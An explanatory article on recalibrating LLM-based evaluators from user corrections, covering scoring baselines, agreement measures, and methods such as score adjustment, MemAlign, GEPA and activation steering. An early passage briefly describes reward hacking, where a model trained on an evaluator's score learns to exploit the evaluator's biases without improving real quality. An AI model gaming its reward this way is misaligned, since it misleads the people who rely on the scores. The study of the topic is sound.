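# Letting users recalibrate an AI evaluator: drift, steering and meaningful override

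## What an AI evaluator's baseline is and what a user's correction can change

An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores or ranks work against stated criteria. The work can come from people, such as student essays, or from other AI systems, such as a customer service chatbot's replies. Most evaluators today are large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and researchers usually call these evaluators "LLM judges". *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sorts evaluators by their input and output. Some take one piece of work at a time, while others take several side by side. They most often give each piece a score, but some rank the pieces or pick the best one.

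The evaluator's instructions usually contain a rubric, the written criteria and scale it must apply. A rubric can be quite mechanical. In the call-centre product that Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics* describes, it is a scorecard of questions that lists the permitted answers to each and the points for each answer.

Organisations use evaluators mainly because people cannot read everything. Supervisors who review support conversations by hand often get through less than 1 percent of them, according to Google Cloud, which sells its evaluator as a way to score all of them, whether a person or a chatbot handled them. Schools and testing companies have a similar reason to automate essay grading. Evaluators also help to train other models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward, and an evaluator's score can serve as that reward. Microsoft offers model-based graders for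 this purpose. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on medical and science questions with each of five evaluators in turn, and the choice of evaluator alone produced a substantial spread in the results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as a sum of true quality, the evaluator's biases and random noise. Training can therefore raise the score by teaching the model to produce answers that the biases favour, even if their true quality does not improve.

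### The scoring baseline

A rubric leaves open how good the work has to be. An evaluator's scoring baseline is the level it treats as normal, meaning the score or pass mark it gives to work of a given quality. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives an example in which only the baseline changes. Two versions of an evaluator share the same model, 0-to-4 scale and criteria, but the instructions for one reserve the top score for flawless work and require the lower score whenever two neighbouring scores both seem to fit.

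Baselines differ a lot in practice, and the usual statistics don't show it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models ranked the essays about equally well, with correlations to the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equally strict. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. On a set of English essays, each scored twice by trained raters, the models varied in strictness 8 to 15 times as much as the raters did.

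Evaluators also don't all err in the same direction. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve models were stricter than the human scores, while in *Rating the Raters* (2026), where the task was to rate hate speech, every model was more lenient than the median human rater. Finding an evaluator's baseline therefore requires comparing its scores with people's, because it can't be inferred from the evaluator's name or rubric.

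Skipping that comparison can leave serious weaknesses undetected. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a set of evaluators at Meta that had scored conversations between customers and business chatbots for over a year before anyone audited the whole set against independently reviewed human labels. The audit used the net detection rate, which is the share of real defects that the evaluators catch minus the share of sound conversations that they wrongly flag. A perfect evaluator scores 1, and random guessing scores 0. On failures that were the chatbot's own fault, Meta's evaluators scored −0.022. Human reviewers working alongside them had been compensating for this weakness. After several rounds of audit and revision, the evaluators scored 0.550, compared with 0.611 for human reviewers who had the evaluators' help.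 Even those reviewers fell well short of 1, so human labels need checking too.

### One corrected reply

Suppose a company has an evaluator score its customer-support replies from 1 to 5. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The reply apologises and offers a replacement but doesn't include a delivery date, and the evaluator gives it a 3. A team leader reads the exchange, thinks the reply did what the customer needed, and changes the score to 4.

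That change is a correction, a user's statement that a score was wrong, given as a new score, a vote or a written explanation. The company's records may then show a 4 for this reply while nothing else changes. In that case the team leader has made an override, a human decision that replaces the evaluator's score in one case. Or similar replies may score higher from then on. This is recalibration, a change, based on corrections, in how the evaluator scores later cases.

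Products differ in whether a user's correction recalibrates the evaluator. In the quality-assurance software of Zendesk, a customer-service software company, a reviewer who disagrees with an automatic score cannot edit it. The reviewer instead submits a different rating for that conversation, and the software tracks automatic and human ratings in separate totals. Users who want stricter or softer automatic scoring can send Zendesk examples with their reasons, which may change the scoring in the long run, though the company doesn't guarantee it. *Aligning LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Preferences* (Chase, 2024) announced a different design for LangSmith, a tool for testing AI applications. LangSmith stores users' corrections as worked examples and adds them to the evaluator's instructions the next time it runs, so correcting the evaluator also recalibrates it.

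Google's product separates appealing an assessment from changing the evaluator. A person who disagrees with one assessment can appeal and have it reviewed again, according to Google Cloud's *Conversation assessments*. Whoever runs the scorecard is responsible for changing the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Get started with Quality AI* describes the steps: uploading example conversations with the expected answers, starting a calibration that takes four to eight hours, and launching a new version. Changing the standard therefore requires a deliberate decision and happens at an identifiable time.

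The team leader's click may look the same on screen under any of these designs. The new score does not show whether "similar" replies are those about broken parcels, those without a delivery date, those from this team, or all replies that would have received a 3. If the evaluator is to learn from the correction, the software or the model has to supply that definition.

### Who corrects, and who gets the score

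Four parties have a stake in the team leader's 4. The operator owns the standard and wants scores to be comparable across teams and from month to month. The user making the correction wants this particular score to be right. The person or system being scored would prefer a higher score, other things being equal. The fourth party is anyone who relies on the scores without seeing how they were produced, such as a manager who sets bonuses, a customer choosing between firms, or a developer who trains the next chatbot on them.

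The first three can easily be the same people, even when everyone acts in good faith. A team leader responsible for the team's average is correcting the evaluator that measures the leader's own work, and if the team also set up the evaluator, it owns the standard too. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at the financial company Nubank, which built both a support chatbot and the evaluators that scored it. Nubank tuned the evaluators to the majority verdicts and written explanations of three operations analysts, which raised the evaluators' accuracy on one criterion from 58 to 73 percent. It then used the scores to drop weak versions of the chatbot. Customers' ratings of their own satisfaction provided an independent check on the evaluators. Versions with fewer failures by the evaluators' count also received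 higher satisfaction ratings.

Where no such outside measure exists, a user with something to gain can steer the evaluator, which means giving corrections that don't reflect their honest judgement in order to move the standard in their favour. Honest users can move the standard too. A support agent is much more likely to contest a 3 that should have been a 4 than a 4 that should have been a 3, and the resulting bias in the corrections is called selection skew. If the evaluator learns from those corrections, its scores may rise gradually even though nobody lied or chose a softer standard. This is drift, meaning a change in the scoring standard over time that nobody decided on.

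### Measuring agreement with people

Determining whether a correction has made an evaluator better or worse requires a number for how far its scores are from human judgement. For example, suppose five support replies, including reply A about the broken parcel, each have a trusted human score and a score from the evaluator. A score of 4 or more is a pass.

| Reply | Human score | Evaluator's score | Difference | Human verdict | Evaluator's verdict |
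|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −1 | pass | fail |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | fail | fail |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 | pass | pass |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | fail | fail |
| E | 4 | 5 | +1 | pass | pass |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two sets of scores, ignoring sign. Here it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6 points. The signed differences average only −0.2, because the generous score for reply E cancels one of the harsh ones. The signed average measures how strict or lenient the evaluator is overall, while the mean absolute error measures how far off a typical score is. Real evaluators show the same gap. The evaluators in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, scored 0.21 points below people on average but had a mean absolute error of 0.69, so most of their error did not come from strictness.

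Mean absolute error captures differences in score level that correlation misses. An evaluator that marks every reply exactly one point too low correlates perfectly with the human scores but has an error of 1.0. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, reports both measures for this reason. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also reports both, for a task close to the parcel example. Three people scored 200 complaint-handling dialogues on a five-point scale, and the study compared five candidate evaluators with them, using correlation for the order of the scores and mean absolute error for their level.

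For verdicts such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is the share of cases on which evaluator and human agree. In the table it is four out of five, or 0.80. But two raters who hand out passes at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The human passes 3 replies in 5 and the evaluator 2 in 5, so by chance both would pass a reply with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and both would fail it with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. That makes p_e 0.48, and κ = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. An evaluator that passed all five replies would still agree with the human on three of them, but its kappa would be 0. Gupta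 and colleagues found this at Nubank, where one untuned model gave every test case the same label and so had a kappa of 0 with a second model.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower an evaluator's score substantially. One data set in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 evaluators on a standard set of paired chatbot answers and found raw agreement of about 85 percent but a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out pairs that people had called a tie. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.801 between human raters on its own task of judging whether answers are accurate.

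In its basic form, kappa penalizes a 3 against a 4 as much as a 1 against a 5, so it suits verdicts better than scales. It can also fall sharply when nearly all cases carry one label, even though the raters almost always agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for that reason. A support team whose replies nearly all pass would soon run into this problem.

### Why neither a fixed evaluator nor an obedient one will do

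If the team leader's 4 is only an override, it corrects the record for reply A but leaves the evaluator unchanged. The evaluator will give the next reply of the same kind a 3 again. An evaluator that never learns from corrections repeats its errors, so a person has to catch each one, and if reviewers still read only one conversation in a hundred, they will miss most of them.

The crudest way for the evaluator to learn from the correction is to add a point to every score, up to the maximum of 5. Replies A and C are then scored correctly, but B and D, which were right before, are now a point too high, and E is still a point too high. The mean absolute error stays at 0.6, while the average signed error goes from −0.2 to +0.6 and kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.55. The team leader was correct about reply A, but applying that correction to every score did not make the evaluator more accurate overall.

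Recalibration is rarely as blunt as a uniform shift, but Sunkavalli tried one on real essays and found the same trade-off. With a pass mark of 600, one strict evaluator wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays. After a shift based on 100 human-scored essays, wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent and wrongful passes rose from 1 percent to 16. That is a big improvement, but about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, at least by the scores of the practice websites that served as the human reference. *PromptOps* (2026), a study of how to keep evaluators up to date, warns that rewriting an evaluator's instructions to fix known errors can also spoil cases it used to handle well. Sunkavalli's 100 essays came from across the sample, whereas user corrections come only from the people who choose to make them. Luo and Gao point to evidence that explicit user feedback is sparse and comes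 largely from a small group of users.

An evaluator that learns from every correction has no fixed standard, so a 4 in March and a 4 in October may reflect work of different quality. People who rely on the scores will then see changes in the work that never happened. A model upgrade can have the same effect. Sunkavalli found that when a newer version of one evaluator scored the same essays, the average fell by 133 points, which a school would have read as a steep decline in its pupils' writing. The usual safeguard is an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with trusted human scores. The evaluator rescores these cases after each change so that people can check whether its standard has shifted. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes Sunkavalli studied, but the smallest, of 19 points, needed about a hundred.

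An evaluator that never changes can still stop matching human judgement when users, company policies or the mix of cases change. *PromptOps* calls this "judge drift". People's standards also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models, and found that visitors became steadily more likely to reject both answers from the same unchanged pair of models. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points a year from a base of 17.1 percent. The paper does not treat all of this rise as error to remove, since users' needs may really have grown. It recommends publishing one measure against a fixed standard and another against the current one. For the support company, that would mean one figure for whether its replies have improved since last year and another for whether they satisfy customers now.

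## How a correction enters the evaluator

A general-purpose model has no access to many of the standards a company applies. *MemAlign*, an article from the data software firm Databricks, describes an AI assistant that wrote a database query for a company's revenue by customer segment. The evaluator approved the query because it was correct and efficient. The company's expert rejected it because it used raw tables instead of the certified ones, included cancelled orders and did not convert currencies. Someone who knows the company has to supply rules like these, and can do so with little effort by correcting the evaluator.

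Software can use a correction in five ways. It can adjust each score after the evaluator produces it, show the evaluator the corrected case as an example, turn the user's comment into a general rule, rewrite the evaluator's instructions, or change the numbers inside the model.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

The simplest method leaves the evaluator alone. The software stores pairs of scores, one from the evaluator and one from a person, and fits a formula that converts the first into the second. The formula that Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses for small numbers of pairs is a straight line:

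ŷ = α + βj

Here j is the evaluator's score and ŷ is the corrected score. The offset α moves all scores up or down, and the slope β stretches or squeezes the differences between them. An offset of 0 and a slope of 1 leave the scores unchanged. Morandi's evaluator was off by 0.71 points on average, and a line fitted to 100 pairs brought the average to within 0.08 of the reference. However, the evaluator was simulated, and GPT-4's scores stood in for human ones.

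If the software fits an ordinary least-squares line to the five support replies in the earlier table, correcting one score changes the results for other replies too. If the team leader had left reply A at 3, the line would be ŷ = 0.65 + 0.81j. With the corrected score of 4, it becomes ŷ = 1.12 + 0.73j. Every reply that the evaluator scores 3 now gets 3.31 instead of 3.08, whether or not it concerns a broken parcel. Every reply that it scores 4 gets 4.04 instead of 3.88, which moves it above the pass mark of 4 unless the software rounds. With a hundred pairs instead of five, one correction would have much less effect.

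A conversion table can replace the line. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) converted each of the evaluator's labels into the human label that most often went with it in about 100 calibration cases. On one medical task, a nurse had marked many questions "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Most of the correction consisted of converting one label into the other, and agreement rose from between 5 and 11 percent to between 68 and 80 percent. Across 29 tasks the average relative gain was 142 percent, but most of that came from two tasks where agreement started very low, and on several others the table changed nothing.

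For an evaluator that gives a probability of passing, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applies the same idea to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In that paper's formula, p is the evaluator's probability and p′ the corrected one:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula raises an estimated 38 percent chance of passing to 50 percent. This has the same effect as lowering the pass mark from 50 to 38 percent. The formula can also include features of the case, such as its topic, so a support company could adjust only its replies about parcels.

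A score adjustment takes effect as soon as the software refits the formula, and it can apply to old scores as well as new ones. It is easy to undo because the original scores still exist. The operator can drop one pair and refit, or discard the formula.

Its main weakness is that the formula uses only the score. The evaluator gave both reply A and reply B a 3, but one deserved a 4 and the other a 3, and the formula would correct both in the same way. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 evaluator set-ups with people who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The people found 61.1 percent of the answers acceptable, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. Recalibration removed most of the average bias, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the remaining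 variation is probably noise, since only one person rated each answer. Even so, the method corrects averages much better than individual scores.

Recalibration can also squeeze scores together at the ends of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the evaluators were stricter than a panel of doctors, and recalibration raised all their scores. Since 5 was still the maximum, the scores bunched near the top and the differences between the tested models shrank. Morandi warns that if the slope is probably below about 0.3, the evaluator barely follows human judgement on that rubric, and the operator should look at its instructions instead of correcting its scores.

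### Showing the evaluator corrected cases

In LangSmith, a reviewer can open a score, replace it and attach an explanation, as LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* describes. LangSmith stores the case as a worked example, with the new score and any explanation. This may take a minute or two, according to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*. Users can edit the stored examples later. The examples are a form of few-shot prompting, which works because language models often imitate examples in their instructions.

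The evaluator gets five examples by default. While the store holds five or fewer, the evaluator gets reply A with every reply it scores, including replies about refunds or lost passwords. The effect on its scores depends on the model. The evaluator might stop marking down replies that lack a delivery date, become a little more generous in general, or hardly change at all. An explanation such as "the replacement was what mattered, and the date follows by email" makes the first result more likely than a score of 4 alone would.

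Once there are more than five corrections, LangSmith picks five at random. With 50 in the store and a fresh draw for each run, reply A would appear in one run out of ten on average. Two almost identical replies could then get different scores because the evaluator was given different examples. The team leader who corrected reply A might see the correction affect one run but not the next.

There is little evidence on how much this helps. Chase gave no measurements when announcing the feature. van den Burg and colleagues tried a related set-up, with one example for each possible label. Average agreement with people rose by 0.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14 percent for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4 percent for Llama 3 70B. Those models are now old, and the examples were cases on which people agreed, not necessarily ones the evaluator had got wrong. Showing a current model its own corrected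 mistakes may well work better.

### Turning comments into rules

MemAlign makes more use of the explanation. It is the default method for adapting evaluators in MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications, according to MLflow's *Judge Alignment*. It stores general rules and individual cases separately.

In one of Databricks' examples, a customer support chatbot replied to a frustrated customer who had been charged twice for a subscription. It explained that a change of payment method had caused the second charge and that one charge would be reversed within five to seven business days. The evaluator approved the reply because it answered the question, gave the cause and included a timeline. The expert disagreed, commenting that the reply was accurate but too cold, and that it should have begun with reassurance and ended with an offer of support.

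When the operator runs MemAlign on a batch of such comments, a language model turns each one into a general rule. Here the rule might be "Replies to frustrated customers should open with reassurance." MemAlign adds the rule to its list and stores the conversation, with the expert's verdict, as a case.

Suppose the chatbot then answers a complaint about a late refund, correctly but curtly. MemAlign puts every stored rule into the evaluator's instructions. It then finds the stored cases most like the new reply using an embedding model, which converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* sets the default at five retrieved cases. The evaluator therefore scores the refund reply using the original rubric, the rule about reassurance and probably the double-charge conversation, and it may fail a reply that it would have passed the week before.

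Other evaluators also keep lessons from past evaluations. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls this "experience memory" and describes stores of past failures, scenario types and critique templates.

In MemAlign, the rule and the case can affect very different numbers of replies. If the team leader explains the 4 for reply A, the stored case will mainly affect other replies about broken parcels, because the evaluator retrieves it for those. The evaluator uses the rule for every reply, so the rule's effect depends on how the language model words it. From the team leader's comment, the model could reasonably write a narrow rule, such as "Don't lower the score of a replacement offer because it lacks a delivery date", or a broad one, such as "A reply that meets the customer's need deserves at least a 4", which would change scores across the whole company.

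Databricks reports that, on ten datasets with different scoring criteria, adapting an evaluator with MemAlign on up to 50 examples cost about $0.03 and took about 40 seconds. Programs that rewrite the whole prompt cost $1 to $5 and took 9 to 85 minutes. Each later evaluation with MemAlign takes up to a second longer because of the search. Databricks also ran a wider comparison across five kinds of judgement, using 50 examples from each dataset for learning and the rest for testing. On unseen cases, MemAlign beat the rewriting programs at judging whether answers were correct and did about as well as they did on the other kinds. Its accuracy often exceeded 90 percent on cases it had already learned from, but this is weaker evidence because MemAlign can retrieve the very case it is scoring.

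A second test from the company is closer to everyday use. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues tested nine evaluators that grade data-science notebooks written by a Databricks AI assistant. Each evaluator scores one aspect of a notebook from 1 to 3. Human experts scored 50 notebooks on every aspect that applied and briefly explained their scores. The team split the notebooks into four groups, adapted the evaluators on three and tested them on the fourth, then repeated the process until each group had been used for testing.

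Mean absolute error fell sharply on three aspects: from 0.680 to 0.180 (74 percent) for model training, from 0.562 to 0.125 (78 percent) for the use of trained models, and from 0.474 to 0.053 (89 percent) for the handling of missing data. The other six aspects showed no significant improvement. Several had little error to remove, and error on data exploration rose slightly, though not significantly. The experts disagreed most about data exploration, so their comments conflicted.

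The evaluators had the same written rubric as the experts but still scored too generously. Learning from about 50 graded notebooks closed most of the gap between their scores and the experts' where it was widest. The test is small and comes from the company behind the method, but it used notebooks that the evaluators had not learned from.

Nosov and colleagues also ran the evaluators with the rules alone, without retrieved cases. The gain on missing data disappeared, and the error of an evaluator that had been nearly right about the logging of experiments rose from 0.062 to 0.396. They had suspected that 50 varied notebooks were too few to supply useful matches and that the cases might confuse the evaluator. But a rule drawn from a few comments can be too broad, and the cases seem to help the evaluator recognize where it stops applying.

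Rules can also contradict each other. MemAlign lets users delete or overwrite old records, and MLflow has an "unalign" command that removes what the evaluator learned from chosen cases, but someone still has to notice which records are out of date. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a related system for AI agents in which the model settles conflicts in favour of the newest feedback. It replaced a stored rule to "avoid experimental language" with one to "embrace lexical anarchy" after a single user's correction. An evaluator built this way would apply the most recent commenter's standard whenever feedback conflicted.

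### Rewriting the instructions

People have long revised rubrics by hand. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) adjusted an evaluator's rubric until the evaluator agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.70, and only then used its verdicts to improve another AI system. Prompt optimizers automate this work by trying many versions of the instructions and keeping the one that produces scores closest to the human scores.

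SIMBA, from the open-source toolkit DSPy, is one such program. According to DSPy's documentation, it takes 32 cases at a time by default and runs several versions of the instructions on each. For the cases where results vary most from run to run, it either has a language model write a new rule or adds a successful run as an example. It tests the new versions on the same cases and repeats the process up to eight times. Finally, it scores the best versions on the whole training set and returns the one that scores highest.

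If the evaluator wrongly gives reply A a 3 on every run, SIMBA ranks the case low because the score doesn't vary, and may never write a rule about it. The case can rank below one the evaluator gets wrong only occasionally. SIMBA also chooses the final version using the same cases it learned from, so it can choose a version that fits those corrections closely but is no better on new replies.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes a program that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. It picks one, runs it on a few cases and gives a language model the results, the scores and any written feedback. The model works out what went wrong and proposes new wording. If the new prompt does better on those cases, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation case, so a prompt that solves an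 unusual case isn't lost because its average is lower. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

People's explanations can serve as the written feedback, so the team leader's comment on reply A could lead directly to a new line in the rubric. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat a reinforcement-learning method by 6 percent on average on tasks such as answering questions and solving mathematics problems. That shows the search works, but they did not test it on evaluators. For evaluators, MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* requires at least ten cases with human assessments and recommends including written reasons.

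The new instructions apply to every later case. A rewrite may answer the delivery-date question narrowly or broadly, or leave reply A at 3 because the version chosen matched more of the other corrections. *PromptOps* warns that a rewrite can also make the evaluator misjudge cases it previously got right.

Cost discourages frequent rewriting. Databricks measured a cost of a few dollars per run with GEPA on a light setting, but DSPy's *Optimizers* warns that one run can cost hundreds of dollars. Each run produces a file that the operator can save, read and compare with the previous version. The operator can easily go back to the old file, but removing the influence of reply A alone is hard because many corrections together shaped the final wording. The dependable way is to run the optimizer again without reply A.

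### Changing the numbers inside the model

Only operators who run the model themselves can use the remaining methods. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and processes the vectors through many layers. In soft prompt tuning, the operator puts extra vectors before the text's vectors and trains them until the model's scores match the human scores. The extra vectors don't correspond to words, and the model itself doesn't change.

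*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tried this on chatbot replies to online shoppers, a close match for the support company. The researchers used 9,615 replies, each rated by three people for bias, toxicity and personalization, and trained 32 vectors for each combination of model and criterion. Agreement with people rose in all 12 combinations. With its trained vectors, the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open model, agreed with the human ratings better than two of OpenAI's GPT models that had only the written rubric. The reported results are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the better of two training set-ups by their test scores.

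They then removed the written rubric and gave the model only vectors. Qwen's scores matched people's slightly better than before, but they also read off its score differently, which may explain the improvement. Llama 3.1's scores matched less well. For Qwen, then, 32 vectors that people can't read were enough to encode the scoring standard. An operator could change what earns a 4 by replacing the vectors, without changing the wording of the published rubric.

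Human-Residual Steering works deeper in the model. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, adjust the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, at a single layer:

h′ = h + s · V · a(x)

Here h is the original activations and h′ the adjusted ones. V is a small set of directions learned from human ratings, a(x) is how far to move along each direction for case x, and s is the overall strength. Unlike a fixed shift, the adjustment differs from case to case, so the scores for replies A and B could move by different amounts even though both began at 3. The method is meant to match the whole spread of people's ratings, including their disagreements, whereas most others are meant to match an average or a majority.

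Lyu and colleagues tested Human-Residual Steering on 14 sets of human ratings, using a measure of distance that is 0 when the predicted and actual spreads of ratings are identical. The original evaluator averaged 0.565, the best method that adjusted only the output reached 0.377, and Human-Residual Steering reached 0.352. Fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights or small additions to them, did best at 0.338, but it trained 10.1 million parameters, compared with 115,000 for Human-Residual Steering. Lyu and colleagues report that their method can worsen predictions that were already accurate, and that what it learns for one criterion transfers poorly to others.

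One correction among thousands has almost no effect on this kind of training. Together, though, the corrections can change how the evaluator behaves on every case, and nobody can find out why by reading the new weights. If the operator keeps the trained part in a separate file, removing that file restores the original model. Removing only reply A generally requires retraining without it.

### Comparing reach and reversibility

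| Method | What the software stores | Later cases it affects | How soon | How to undo one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score adjustment | Pairs of scores | All, or all with a given score | At once | Drop the pair and refit |
| Corrected examples (LangSmith) | The case, new score and explanation | All whose prompt includes the example | A minute or two | Edit the stored example |
| Rules and retrieved cases (MemAlign) | A rule and the case | All through the rule, similar ones through the case | Seconds to minutes after someone starts it | Remove that feedback with "unalign" |
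| Rewritten instructions (SIMBA, GEPA) | A new prompt | All | Minutes to hours | Rerun without it |
| Vectors, activations or weights | Trained numbers | All | After a training run | Retrain without it |

The team leader makes the same change from 3 to 4 in every row. With retrieved cases alone, the change might affect only the next reply about a broken parcel. With a table that turns 3s into 4s, it affects every reply that would have received a 3, including those like reply B that deserved a 3.

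A correction that affects every score in the company can still be easy to undo if it is kept as a separate record. A score adjustment is kept this way, so someone can find it and ask who made it, and the operator can reverse it in a moment. Retraining can affect just as many scores, but it doesn't keep each correction separate, so the operator can't remove a single one from the result.

LangSmith and MLflow also differ in who starts the change, which the table doesn't show. In LangSmith, the correction takes effect without further action. In MLflow, someone has to run the alignment, and Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends registering the result under a new name and comparing it with the old evaluator on test cases. This is slower, but it gives the operator a chance to catch a bad change before it affects anyone's score.

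### Whose corrections the tests used

The good results above come from studies in which the people giving the scores did not choose which cases to review. Nosov and colleagues' experts graded every applicable aspect of all 50 notebooks, including those the evaluators had already scored correctly. Janusko and colleagues had three people rate every reply, and van den Burg and colleagues chose their calibration cases at random.

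Databricks asks its customers to take similar care. It recommends using domain experts, preferably several, who explain their ratings and cover both common and unusual examples. At least 30 percent of the examples should be poor work. Ten examples are enough to start, and 50 to 100 give better results. The company says the procedure improves agreement with people by 30 to 50 percent, but it does not describe a test behind that figure.

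Morandi states the assumption formally for score adjustments. The scored pairs must come from the same mix of cases the evaluator will face later, and neither the evaluator nor the human standard may change in between. If the pairs over-represent one end of the scale, the slope will be wrong. The other methods depend on a similar assumption, since a rule drawn from unusual cases can mislead the evaluator about ordinary ones.

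A team leader who corrects scores during a normal working day meets none of these conditions. Those corrections are a skewed sample because people choose which scores to correct, and LangSmith stores whatever they submit. If the first five corrections all raise a 3 to a 4, the evaluator will receive five examples of replies it scored too low and none of replies that deserved a 3.

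## What users' corrections contain: errors, changes of mind and one-sided complaints

Users often correct a score because the evaluator got it wrong. But their corrections also depend on what they were looking for that day, which scores they chose to check, and what score they saw before making up their minds. Stored corrections can therefore misrepresent the evaluator's mistakes even when everyone is honest.

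### Working out the criteria while grading

People often start grading before they know exactly what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) with EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers check a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and asks the user to grade some outputs thumbs up or down. While the user grades, it writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for an LLM, and keeps the one that best matches the grades.

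Nine practitioners who had built LLM products each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. They had to check the output of a model that read 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model was supposed to name up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, and describe each in a sentence. It was not supposed to extract hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" and saw it in five of the nine participants. Participants sometimes added a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two others began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, both wanted to require only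 that most of the entities were proper nouns.

Criteria drift is a change in a person's own standard, and it can cause a separate drift in an evaluator's standard. Suppose an evaluator learns from a team leader's first ten corrections, and the team leader then relaxes one of the rules behind them. The evaluator will keep applying the old rule. In LangSmith, the team leader would have to remember to edit the stored examples. Several EvalGen participants did want to go back and change their grades.

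Users can even give grades they don't believe in. One participant twice gave an output a thumbs down only to be consistent with earlier grades. That is good practice when labelling data by a fixed rule, but it would teach an evaluator a standard the participant had already begun to doubt.

Two people can also use the same words for different criteria. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should extract nothing from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. If they worked for the same company, their corrections to its evaluator would conflict even though neither person would be mistaken.

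Nine people in one short session can't show how common any of this is, or whether their criteria would have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would have, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. A new version of the model would produce different outputs, which might lead people to revise their criteria again. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their pupils make.

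### Rating the same idea twice

People can also keep the same criteria but apply them more strictly or more leniently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas in the researcher's own field and one idea from a recent paper by other scientists. The idea from the paper was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would be repeated. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

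Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings. They made a linear adjustment to the score for each quality and estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall score. The evaluator then picked each person's six AI ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100 as before.

The evaluator's choices seemed to be an improvement, but the researchers rating the ideas had also raised their scores for the repeated, unchanged idea by 0.44 points on average. Once Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the improvement disappeared. Without the repeated idea, they would have credited the evaluator with a gain that may have come from raters becoming more generous.

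The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.44 runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers may not have become more generous at all. It is safer to conclude that the study can't show whether the evaluator improved or the panel became more lenient. Nearly half of the second-round AI ideas had also appeared in the first round, which left the evaluator less room to show a gain.

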